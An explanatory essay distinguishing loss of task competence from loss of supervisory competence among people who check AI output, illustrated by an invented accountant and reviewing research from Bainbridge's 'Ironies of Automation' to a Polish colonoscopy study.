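# Task competence and supervisory competence: two kinds of deskilling in work with AI

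## What are the two kinds of deskilling?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. People worried about it before AI, because when a machine takes over a piece of work, the people who used to do it get less practice and after some years do it worse. When AI systems write code, read scans or draft financial documents, the people who work with them often stay on to check the output, so they have two abilities to lose. *Task competence* is the ability to do the assisted task to standard without the automated system. *Supervisory competence* is the ability to tell when the system's work is wrong, without rejecting too much that is right.

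Suppose an accountant spent ten years preparing monthly reports for small firms. She matched ledgers to bank statements, spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, and booked expenses that belonged to the month but had no invoice yet. Then her employer bought software that does all of this, and her job became reading and approving each report. Five years later the software goes down for a week, and she finds she has lost the task competence to produce a report a client would accept. She remembers what depreciation is, but not how to work out the schedules or in what order to close the books.

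The software comes back and makes a mistake. A client has repaid part of a bank loan, and the software has booked the whole payment as an expense, when only the interest is one. The report still balances and looks the way it always looks, but the profit is several thousand too low. Before the software came she would have stopped at that line. Now she approves it, and she would miss it even if a colleague told her that the report contained an error and gave her the afternoon to find it. She has lost supervisory competence. (This accountant is invented, though researchers have documented a real accounting firm that lost its skills to automation.)

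The two losses need different tests. For task competence, a tester measures *unaided performance*, which is what a person achieves without the system. That does not work for supervisory competence, since without the system there is nothing to supervise. The tester has to show the person the system's output and know in advance which parts of it are wrong. One way is to use a *seeded error*, a known error that someone plants among verified cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting such errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own).

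The kind of error a reviewer faces matters a great deal. A *silent defect* is an error in the system's output that no test, alarm or visible failure reveals. The misbooked loan payment is one until someone compares the loan balance with the lender's statement. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, gave each of its 36 participants two tasks with a silent defect, two with a blatant defect and two with none. This design separates how well people notice a hidden mistake from how well they notice an obvious breakdown.

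Supervisory competence also requires accepting good work. An accountant who sends back every report will catch every error, but her reviews will be worthless because they don't distinguish good reports from bad ones. A fair score has to count both the good reports she rejects and the bad ones she accepts, which is why researchers use signal detection theory.

### Four combinations

A person can keep or lose each ability, which gives four possible states.

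| | Supervisory competence kept | Supervisory competence lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Task competence kept** | The accountant still prepares one client's report by hand each month, and she catches the errors in the software's reports. | She can build a report from a ledger, but she no longer spots a wrong one by reading it. |
| **Task competence lost** | She cannot prepare a report, but she knows which figures to compare with outside records, and she sends back the reports that fail. | She approves whatever arrives and could not replace it. |

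A person can lose the ability to do a task and still be able to supervise it when the result is easy to check. Someone who has forgotten how to solve a quadratic equation can still substitute a proposed answer and see whether the result is zero. Our accountant can compare the loan balance with the bank's statement without remembering how to close the books. But *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, points out that the work for which AI is most useful, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, has no such bounded check, and that there "verification collapses back into full competence". Whether the bottom left cell of the table is a safe position therefore depends on the task at least as much as on the person.

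In the opposite case, the accountant keeps her task competence but loses her supervisory competence. Suppose that before the software came, she prepared reports and reviewed the drafts of junior staff. Afterwards she still prepared one client's report by hand, but the juniors' drafts stopped coming, and she began approving the software's reports without really reading them. She has stayed in practice at preparing reports but not at finding someone else's error in a finished one. She could still catch the loan mistake by preparing the whole report again and comparing the two, but then the software would save no work. The example shows only that the definitions allow this case, and how often it occurs is an empirical question.

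### Lapses that look like lost ability

A missed error is weak evidence of deskilling, because people whose skills are intact also miss errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish among a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, a reviewer who defers to the system, and an expert who has not followed the current situation. It is also useful to distinguish deferring to the system's advice from simply checking less.

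*Automation complacency* is a lapse of attention in which people check a system less because it has been reliable. For example, the accountant skims the software's output because it has been right for forty months and the phone is ringing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

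*Automation bias* is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the software recommends the wrong tax category and the accountant accepts it, she makes an error of commission. If it marks the report "no anomalies" and she therefore doesn't check, she makes an error of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, so the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest. If experts whose skills are intact show both complacency and automation bias, then a study in which experts overlook a machine's errors does not by itself show deskilling.

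Being out of touch with the current situation is different from losing a skill. Suppose the accountant returns from two months' leave and doesn't know that a client bought another company while she was away. Half the figures look wrong to her, and she can't tell which really are. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*, which is a person's grasp of the relevant facts as they stand now, and describe the operator as "out of the loop". She can catch up by spending a morning with the client's file and doesn't need retraining.

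A tester can separate these cases by telling the reviewer that the report contains an error, hiding the software's verdict, and providing the background and plenty of time. A reviewer who now finds the error had the ability all along and was not using it. One who still misses it has lost the ability, never had it, or has met an error that she could not have caught even at her best. A measurement from before the software was introduced would help to distinguish these explanations. In practice the cases overlap over the years, since a reviewer who skims for long enough also stops practising, and complacency may well be one cause of real loss. Mitchell and colleagues list skill atrophy, reduced vigilance and overreliance together as effects of sustained AI use. An organisation choosing a remedy needs to know whether a reviewer lacks the ability or is not using it, because refresher courses will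 do little for a skilled reviewer who has too many reports to read.

### Deskilling and never-skilling

The accountant's firm also hires a graduate after it adopts the software. He has never closed a set of books by hand and, like her, he misses the loan error because he sees nothing odd about it. But he hasn't lost an ability, because he never had it. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire an ability because the system did the work from the start.

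The word "deskilling" comes up mostly in writing on medical training. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a skill can fail. Deskilling is regression through disuse, never-skilling is failure to acquire a competency that should have formed, and *mis-skilling* is acquiring a flawed competency that is mistaken for real learning. The paper mentions a second-year resident (a doctor in training) who had an AI-generated note of flawless structure and detail but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This is worrying, but it cannot by itself show which failure occurred, because nobody knows whether the resident could have explained the reasoning a year earlier. To demonstrate deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier measurement, or at least good grounds for thinking that the ability once existed.

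The distinction also affects when the damage appears. In *Ontological deskilling*, a review and critique of the medical debate, Germenis (2026) reports the warning that trainees who use AI-assisted workflows too early may never acquire foundational competence. A firm's reviews may stay good while it still has staff who learned the work by hand, and the shortfall in competence appears when they retire.

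### Where the concern comes from

Much of this literature starts from a five-page paper, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These generally amount to two duties, monitoring whether the automatic system is working correctly and, when it is not, calling someone more experienced or taking over.

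Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and sets the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge argues that this skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process "may now be an inexperienced one". He will also have trouble interpreting a swinging output, which could come from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged adjustment. And he takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

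It also requires knowledge. Bainbridge claims that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build this sort of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the result. The second claim already contains the idea of never-skilling. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

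The paper also distinguishes lost skill from being out of touch with the current state of the process. It notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have time to do this, however skilled he is.

Later writers tend to compress Bainbridge's argument about monitoring into a single line, as *Ascertaining Learning* does when it says that disuse erodes the very skills monitoring needs. Bainbridge does suggest this. She questions whether an unskilled operator can monitor at all, since in complex operations the monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. But most of the obstacles she lists would defeat an operator who had lost no skill. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display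 for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators told to write down readings to stay alert can do so without noticing what the numbers are. And where a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The 1983 paper therefore argues in detail that disuse destroys task competence, but only suggests, with much less argument, that it also destroys supervisory competence.

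Bainbridge first applies the word "deskilled" to a job reduced to monitoring, which the people doing it find hard to accept. She then applies it to the workers themselves, who hold out for high pay because it is all that remains of their old status. Both uses concern the content of the job and the status it brings. This older sense survives in *From Producing to Validating* (2026), which draws on interviews with freelancers. The paper describes deskilling through disuse and also through a redefinition of the job, as clients generate routine work with AI and pay people to correct it. The market treats that correction as work almost anyone can do, and wages fall, although catching fluent but wrong output takes skill. A job can therefore lose status while the person doing it remains as able as ever.

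### Other names for the same things

"Task competence" and "supervisory competence" are not standard terms, and no standard pair exists. The nearest is probably the distinction between execution and evaluation in Gan (2026), *Execution and Evaluation*, a labour economics paper. Execution is producing a first-pass output, such as by writing code, drafting a report or calculating an estimate. Evaluation is judging whether the output is correct and fit for use. Gan measures both as functions within a job, by scoring 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database. The scores don't directly measure how good anyone is at either function. However, Gan suggests that if people learn to evaluate by executing, automating junior work will reduce the supply of good evaluators, but only once the affected juniors would have become senior. Gan describes this prediction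 as untested.

Gan and Gan use *verification capacity* for people's task-specific ability to detect a specified error when their usual automated checker is unavailable. This is close to supervisory competence but narrower, because it concerns a reviewer who has lost a tool. They add that an organisation can preserve this capacity without preserving every task that taught it, if simulations or designed exercises teach it instead. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes an erosion of "verification competence", but its figures for complex tasks are ratings of how confident people felt about solving problems and checking answers, not measures of how well they did either.

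*Effective human oversight*, the phrase closest to the language of regulation, is a broader term. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails, which needs task competence. Error detection needs supervisory competence. In synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts sound ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Oversight also depends on the organisation. According to Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An accountant who sees the loan error but has no authority to hold back the report fails because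 she lacks causal power, however competent she is.

### How common is the second loss?

By one recent count, losing oversight seems to be a leading risk of AI at work. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built a taxonomy of the risks of workplace AI agents and used it to sort 8,356 scenarios. "Capability erosion" accounts for 1,782 of them (21.3%), and one of its sub-categories, the erosion of decision and oversight, accounts for 1,420 (17.0% of all scenarios). In 97% of the capability-erosion scenarios, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing one.

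These scenarios came from a language model, not from observed events. The researchers gave gpt-4o-mini descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from O\*NET and asked it for up to five risk scenarios for each. The prompt told the model to consider how workers interact with agents, among other things, so some scenarios about overreliance were almost bound to appear. The same model then did the first sorting into categories. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios from their own line of work, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. That is a reason to take the scenarios seriously as possibilities, but it doesn't show how often they occur, and La Malfa and colleagues say that the frequencies describe only the composition of their corpus. The model's training data presumably includes forty years of papers citing Bainbridge, and a second language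 model, which rated all the scenarios, gave them 1.80 out of 5 for originality.

The category also fails to distinguish workers who can no longer check the agent's output from those who simply trust it. It describes workers who "stop questioning, checking, or independently judging" what the agent produces, but the workers in a corpus of scenarios can't be tested to find out why they stopped.

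## Does catching an error take the same skill as doing the work?

The evidence suggests that preparing a report and reviewing one take overlapping skills. Doing the work teaches a good part of what a reviewer needs, but not all of it. Preparing one client's books by hand each month may therefore help the accountant with her reviews, but her employer would still need to protect the reviewing skills that this practice doesn't teach.

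### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Supervisory competence has at least five parts. To catch the misbooked loan repayment, the accountant must know what a correct entry looks like. It helps if she also knows how this particular software tends to fail, such as by sorting payments by payee and treating everything paid to a bank alike. She then has to produce evidence that would expose the error, by getting the lender's statement and comparing its balance with the one in the books. She has to read that evidence correctly, because a difference may be a mistake or just a payment still in transit at the end of the month. And she has to judge when to look harder, since she can't send for a statement for every client every month.

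| Part of supervisory competence | Does doing the task teach it? | Other ways to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what a correct result looks like | Largely | Studying standards and many correct examples |
| Knowing how this system tends to fail | Hardly at all | Seeing its output and learning later which of it was wrong |
| Producing evidence that would expose an error | Partly, since she learns which records exist and how they connect | Training in audit methods |
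| Reading that evidence correctly | Largely | Working through cases with known answers |
| Judging when to look harder | Partly, since a practised eye notices what is odd | Knowing how often the system errs and what an error costs |

These entries are based on reasoning, not measurement, and another job might need different ones. The clearest gap is in knowing how the system fails. Ten years of bookkeeping taught the accountant how people make mistakes. They transpose digits or lose an invoice, often with other signs of haste nearby. But the software formats wrong reports exactly like right ones. She can learn its typical errors only from its output, and only if someone tells her afterwards which reports were wrong.

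People may also handle faults better when they gather the evidence themselves. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which thirty maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some had a support system that made them enter values from the affected equipment, and others had one that diagnosed the fault by itself. Both systems gave the same advice, but the students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. Entering the values may have taught the other students something about the fault, or just kept them alert to it.

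### Prompting, evaluating and editing

Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, divide the work differently. In their model a person assesses the task, writes an input if the system needs one, judges the result, then accepts it, edits it or asks for another. Skill can therefore enter at three points: prompting, evaluating and editing. (They use "deskilling" in the older sense, of a job that comes to need less skill.)

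Editing is the closest of the three to task competence. A reviewer may see that the loan entry is wrong and still not know how to correct it. Evaluating takes more time than editing, at least in programming. Mozannar and colleagues, whom Crowston and Bolici cite, found that programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent over 20% of their time thinking about or verifying its suggestions, and about 10% each on editing them and on writing prompts.

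Crowston and Bolici applied the model to a dozen studies of people working with AI. They found none in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage, but several in which better evaluation did. In one of these, 80 people who assign billing codes to medical records used a system that proposed the codes, while 468 worked without it. The system made everyone faster, but it helped experienced coders most because they could rule out its false suggestions more quickly. The pattern was reversed in a study of 5,179 customer-support agents. With a tool that suggested documents that might solve the customer's problem, novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues per hour, while experienced agents gained almost nothing. An agent who wasn't sure about a document could pass it on and let the customer judge.

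So experience in the task seems to help when the output is hard to judge. The medical coding study supports this only in part, because it measured speed. The experienced coders checked faster, but the quality of the coding reportedly did not change, and nobody showed that they caught more errors.

### Sorting jobs into doing and judging

Gan makes a similar distinction between execution and evaluation in O\*NET's 19,265 task statements. A language model scored each statement from 0 to 100 without seeing the job title, with higher scores for execution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average occupation scored 0.68 for execution, and the average white-collar occupation 0.62. Accountants, proofreaders, underwriters and sports officials scored relatively high on evaluation, while mathematicians and oral surgeons scored high on execution.

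Four people then scored a random sample of 200 statements under the same definition. The model's scores correlated well with their average (0.81), but any two people's scores differed by about 24 points on average and correlated at only 0.52. Even when people use the same definition, they often disagree about where doing the work ends and judging it begins.

The scores show that jobs mix the two functions in different proportions. They cannot show whether the functions draw on one skill or two, because task statements describe what workers do and omit what they had to learn first. People can learn different activities together, as they mostly do with speaking and understanding a language.

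Gan's economic model supplies the missing link by assumption. In simplified form, the equation for a person's skill at evaluating, S, is

S(next period) = (1 − δ) × S(now) + Φ(x)

where δ is the share of the skill that fades each period, x is the amount of execution work the person actually does, and Φ converts that work into skill. The equation has no term for practice at evaluating. If a machine takes over all the execution, x falls to zero and the skill can only fade, however many reports the person reviews. That is a strong assumption. To test it, a researcher would have to give some people practice at doing a task and others practice at watching it, then see who catches more faults.

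### Learning by steering and learning by watching

Kessel and Wickens, two psychologists at the University of Illinois, ran a small version of that test in the 1970s. Their 1978 paper, *The Internal Model*, reported on eighteen male students (the abstract gives sixteen). Each student sat at a small screen where a target moved along a partly predictable path. The task was to keep a cursor on the target while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. In the manual condition, the student steered the cursor with a joystick. In the automatic condition, the student watched a simulated autopilot steer it.

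Several times in each trial the system "failed", changing how the cursor responded to the controls. The position of the stick normally set mostly the cursor's speed, but after a failure it set mostly the cursor's acceleration, so whoever was steering had to anticipate much further ahead to keep the cursor steady. The computer made the change without any notice on the screen, and only when the cursor was close to the target, so that a sudden jump wouldn't reveal it. The student had to pull a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the system gradually returned to normal.

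The experiment ran for six days, split into two three-day halves. One group steered in the first half and monitored in the second, another did the reverse, and a control group monitored throughout. The first day of each half was for training. On each of the other days, the students did fifteen trials of two and a half minutes, with about five failures per trial.

In the first half, the students who steered detected failures faster and more accurately than those who watched, on an accuracy measure that also counted false alarms. After the switch, students who had steered first monitored better than students who began monitoring without having steered. The control group monitored no better in the second half than in the first, even after three days of monitoring with feedback on every trial. Students who moved from monitoring to steering had only a small advantage over those who had started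 out steering, and that advantage had disappeared by the second day of measurement.

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, report the same one-way transfer, again with eighteen subjects. This is probably the journal version of the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The paper adds that monitors with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. Steering had apparently changed what they looked for, rather than only making them more alert or more used to the laboratory.

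Kessel and Wickens had listed three reasons why someone who steers might detect failures better. He forms a steadier mental model of how the system normally behaves, he can test the system by moving the stick, and he gets extra information from the feel of his own hand. Only the mental model can explain the transfer, because a student who has let go of the stick can no longer test anything with it or feel it. The feel of the hand may also matter less than they thought. In a further experiment that Gawron describes, they replaced the joystick with one that offered no resistance, and contrary to their expectation, detection got no worse.

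The mental model corresponds to the accountant's knowledge of what a correct result looks like, and moving the stick to see what happens corresponds to producing evidence. Doing the task gave the students both, but they could keep only the knowledge when they became monitors.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to accountants. The failure was a change in how the cursor handled, which is closely tied to the experience of steering. A misbooked loan is not so closely tied to the experience of doing the accounts. The students who only monitored had never learned to steer this system, so their weakness resembles never-skilling. Nobody retested the former controllers a year later to see whether their advantage had faded, so the experiment offers no evidence about deskilling. It also measured failure detection in both conditions and did not test whether watching makes people better at steering.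 Still, the control group's lack of progress gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will keep improving just by reviewing.

An earlier experiment also complicates the comparison between steering and watching. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) had five student pilots both steer and watch. The pilots responded faster when they steered, but slightly less accurately. Without a second task to distract them, they caught an average of about 48% of the failures while steering and 69% while watching, with similar false-alarm rates. Kessel and Wickens later suggested that people who learn both roles together rely on the visual cues they learned as monitors, even when they are steering and have better cues. When the researchers gave the two roles to separate groups, the advantage of steering was about five times as large.

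### Pilots who did better by watching

One well-known experiment, Ephrath and Curry's *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977), found the opposite. It simulated landings in low visibility. According to Gawron, the subjects were fifteen professional pilots, and the autopilot could control the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither, so a pilot might fly one axis by hand while monitoring the other. The pilots detected a failure significantly faster in an axis they were monitoring than in one they were flying, and the only failures they missed were in an axis they were flying.

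Workload can't fully explain these results. Landing an aircraft by hand in gusty wind is hard work and leaves little attention for anything else, and Ephrath and Curry found that workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored. Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, similarly proposed that controlling helps if it supplies useful cues and leaves the person enough capacity to use them, and otherwise hinders. But when Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of the pilot's role, the role had the dominant effect. When the Illinois researchers gave their students a second tracking task, detection got worse, but the students who steered kept their advantage.

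The kind of failure probably also matters. In the landing experiment, the failures slowly pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot who is steering may correct such a drift as if it were wind, and so remove the sign that something has gone wrong. The Illinois failures changed the handling, which the person steering was well placed to notice. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) gives conditions that Curry and Ephrath worked out, and they fit this reading. Monitors should notice a failure faster than the person steering when steering demands a lot of attention to the steering displays, when the person steering adapts slowly, or when the failure is faint against the background noise.

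But the two experiments also answer different questions. Ephrath and Curry compared pilots by what they were doing when the failure occurred. All of their subjects were professionals, so every monitor already knew how to fly. The transfer result concerns what a monitor had done in the past. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the best person to catch a fault may be someone who can do the task but isn't doing it at the time. If so, the accountant in her first year with the software would be well placed to catch its errors. Ephrath and Curry's result gives no reason to expect the same of the graduate who never learned to close the books, because they tested no monitors like him.

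Even a skilled monitor has less spare attention than she appears to. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, argue that automation may shift a person's workload from acting to perceiving and thinking without reducing it. In the experiments behind this claim, mental arithmetic interfered with monitoring, while a second tracking task interfered with steering. Answering clients' tax questions is more like the arithmetic, so an accountant who does it between reviews may find that it interferes with her reviewing.

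### When checking is easier than doing

The best argument that the two skills can separate is that checking work is often much easier than doing it. For example, substituting a proposed answer into a quadratic equation is easier than solving the equation. But a computer can do that kind of check too, and then the reviewer's skill hardly matters.

Gan's model shows how much depends on the share of checking that a machine can do. Call that share m. If the output is more than people can check, the share of it that gets checked is

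m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity ÷ human checking needed)

If m is 0.2 and there are enough reviewers to check half of the rest, 60% of the output gets checked. If AI then doubles the output and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. If m is 1, all of the output gets checked, however much there is.

Somebody has to run the mechanical check, though, and often nobody does. Gan classified papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that about 52% rested on benchmark results that a reviewer could in principle test by rerunning the code. The conference's reviewers read these papers the same way they read papers built on proofs. Somebody also has to decide what the check should cover. A program that compares every loan balance with the lender's statement would catch the accountant's error every month, but it exists only if someone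 foresaw that kind of error.

People also judge work they could not produce. Many football referees could not play at the level they officiate. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Campero and colleagues in which 50 non-programmers used an AI model to write the code for a web page. Of them, 95% finished, in about the same time as professional programmers. They judged the page by eye and did not have to read the code.

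However, they had a great advantage because the assignment was to copy an existing page, so the correct result was in front of them. Someone who has to decide what the page should do has nothing to compare it with. Visual comparison can also miss errors, since a page can look identical to the original and still be useless to a blind visitor whose software reads it aloud.

Writing might seem a better example, since most people can recognise a good letter without being able to write one. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most. Crowston and Bolici suppose that the participants differed in how well they wrote but not in how well they could judge a text. They may be right, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether participants would have noticed a bad text, because most of those who used ChatGPT handed in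 its text with little or no editing.

### What only a practitioner misses

But checking what is on the page is much easier than noticing what is missing. Suppose the software leaves out December's electricity expense because the bill won't arrive until January. The graduate checks every line in the report, finds that each one matches a document, and approves the report. An accountant who has closed the books every December for ten years would expect the electricity expense and notice that it was missing.

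An experiment on patent searches shows the same problem. A patent examiner has to find earlier patents that would invalidate a new claim, and applicants sometimes word their claims to look unlike anything earlier. Crowston and Bolici report that Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal gave 221 business students a system that suggested search terms drawn from the application. The searches turned up a more precise set of patents that resembled the application, but were unlikely to turn up the one that would invalidate the claim, because it used different words. A newcomer would not be able to tell from the results that the list was incomplete. Advice from an expert, which included adding search terms, made the half of the students who received it more likely to find the patent.

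This supports the reply, because the system's output was not enough without an expert's knowledge. But the students who did better got the relevant piece of that knowledge from written advice, without spending years as patent examiners. A firm could do the same for the electricity bill by giving the graduate a list of expenses every client should have in December, or by having the software compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

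Once a practitioner has described an omission, then, someone who never did the work can look for it. But when tax rules change or clients start doing new things, a list of last year's omissions won't cover the new ones, and somebody has to notice the first case. Reviewers are therefore most likely to manage without task competence when the work is stable and someone nearby still has the competence to update the list.

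### Skilled people who monitor badly

Task competence isn't enough for good supervision, since experienced practitioners are often unreliable monitors. Gawron reports a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, who made the autopilot fail while pilots monitored approaches in a simulator. When the failure made the aircraft drift gently off course, the pilots missed 5 of 216 cases. When the autopilot went dead, they missed 39 of 216 and took about sixteen seconds on average to notice the rest, compared with seven for the drift. A dead autopilot is a kind of omission, because the aircraft carries on as it was and the pilot has to notice that a correction is missing.

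These pilots knew how to fly, so a lack of flying skill can't explain the misses. A caution light reduced them, which suggests that many of the pilots needed only a prompt to look. Much of the problem was probably a lapse of attention, not a missing ability. Parasuraman and colleagues, in work that Gawron also reviews, found something similar with a simulated engine display. People who handled the engine task themselves detected 70% of the malfunctions, while people who monitored an automated version detected fewer than 40%. Pilots detected fewer than 60%, so flying experience may have helped, but they still missed many malfunctions.

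People with more experience at a task can even do worse when they work with AI. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Crowston and Bolici describe, recruiters evaluated job applications with AI systems of different quality. Those with the less accurate system read the applications more carefully and judged them more accurately than those with the better one. Among recruiters with the better system, which still made mistakes, the more experienced did worse than the less experienced. They presumably knew more about what a good application looks like, but that knowledge doesn't help a recruiter who accepts the recommendation without reading the application. More practice at reading applications would not have helped them much. They needed a better sense of when the system was likely to be wrong, which they could not get from recruiting without it.

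## How is the loss of task competence measured, and what has been found?

Testers usually measure unaided performance with a withdrawal test, in which they take away the automated system and score the work people do without it. What they compare the score with determines what it can prove.

Suppose a firm asks its accountants to close a set of books by hand after two years of using software, and they get 75% of the entries right. That score alone doesn't show a loss of skill, because they might have scored the same before they had the software. If they scored 90% on a test then, they have dropped 15 points, but part of the drop may be because the second set of books was harder. So the firm also tests accountants who never had the software. If their scores fell from 90% to 85% over the same two years, the software accounts for about 10 of the 15 points, as long as the two groups were alike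 to begin with. The safest way to make them alike is to choose at random who gets the software.

| What the tester compares the unaided score with | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether people can do the work now | Whether they were ever better at it |
| The same people's earlier score | Whether they have got better or worse | Whether the system caused the change |
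| The score of people who never had the system | Whether users do worse than non-users | Whether users lost the ability or never had it, and whether the groups differed from the start |
| Both, with the system given out by lot | How much of the change the system caused | Whether the ability would soon come back with practice |

The timing of the test matters too. On their first day without the software, the accountants may do badly because they are out of the habit, and a week later they may be back to normal. A second test after some practice would show whether they had lost the ability.

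The studies of doctors, pilots and accountants that people cite most often all fall short of the last row of the table.

### Fewer polyps found in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks on the screen anything resembling a polyp. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

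*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used the AI only on some days, following the schedule of a larger trial. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months after its introduction with those from the three months before. They excluded the first 100 examinations after the introduction at each centre, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

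The comparison covered 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 before the doctors had worked with it and 648 after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later examinations (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

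The study measured task competence, because the doctors were looking for polyps with the AI off. It did not test whether they had stopped catching the AI's mistakes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker said that the work highlighted automation bias, but the doctors had no AI advice to follow and no marks to wait for in these examinations. To measure supervisory competence, a researcher could show doctors recordings in which the AI had missed some known polyps and marked some healthy folds of tissue, and count how many of each error they caught.

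The two abilities probably overlap a good deal in this job. A doctor who misses a polyp with the AI off may well miss the same polyp when the AI is on but fails to mark it. Judging whether a mark surrounds a real polyp is a different skill, though, and the Polish figures don't measure it.

### Did the doctors get worse?

The study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and it had no comparison group working without it, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop.

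Other conditions changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, also writing for the Science Media Centre, suggested that the doctors may simply have had less time or been more tired. Even a skilled doctor will find fewer polyps if they hurry the withdrawal, when they draw the camera back out and inspect the bowel wall. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which would have helped to check Osmani's suggestion.

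Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also raises the missing withdrawal times but is more concerned that the patients differed between periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), and more of them were men (45% against 38%). Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences would have opposite effects on the number of adenomas found. The researchers adjusted for both, but their model recorded age only as under or over 60. They did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and adjustment cannot make up for that missing information.

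The examinations done with AI in the second period give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had managed unaided in the autumn. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, but if AI helps at all, one would expect the assisted rate to be above the old unaided one. Working with AI may have weakened the doctors' skills by more than its help could make up. Or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been rushed, in which case part of the unaided drop has nothing to do with skill. Budzyń and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to the first. They suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials had got worse at the unaided examinations used as the comparison.

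The drop was also uneven. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by about 12 points, while the two centres that started at 22 to 23% fell much less. One would expect this if the first centre's rate had been high that autumn by chance, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two-thirds of them patients of the women. The numbers are too small to explain the difference, but the average combines a large drop among a few doctors with a slight one among the rest.

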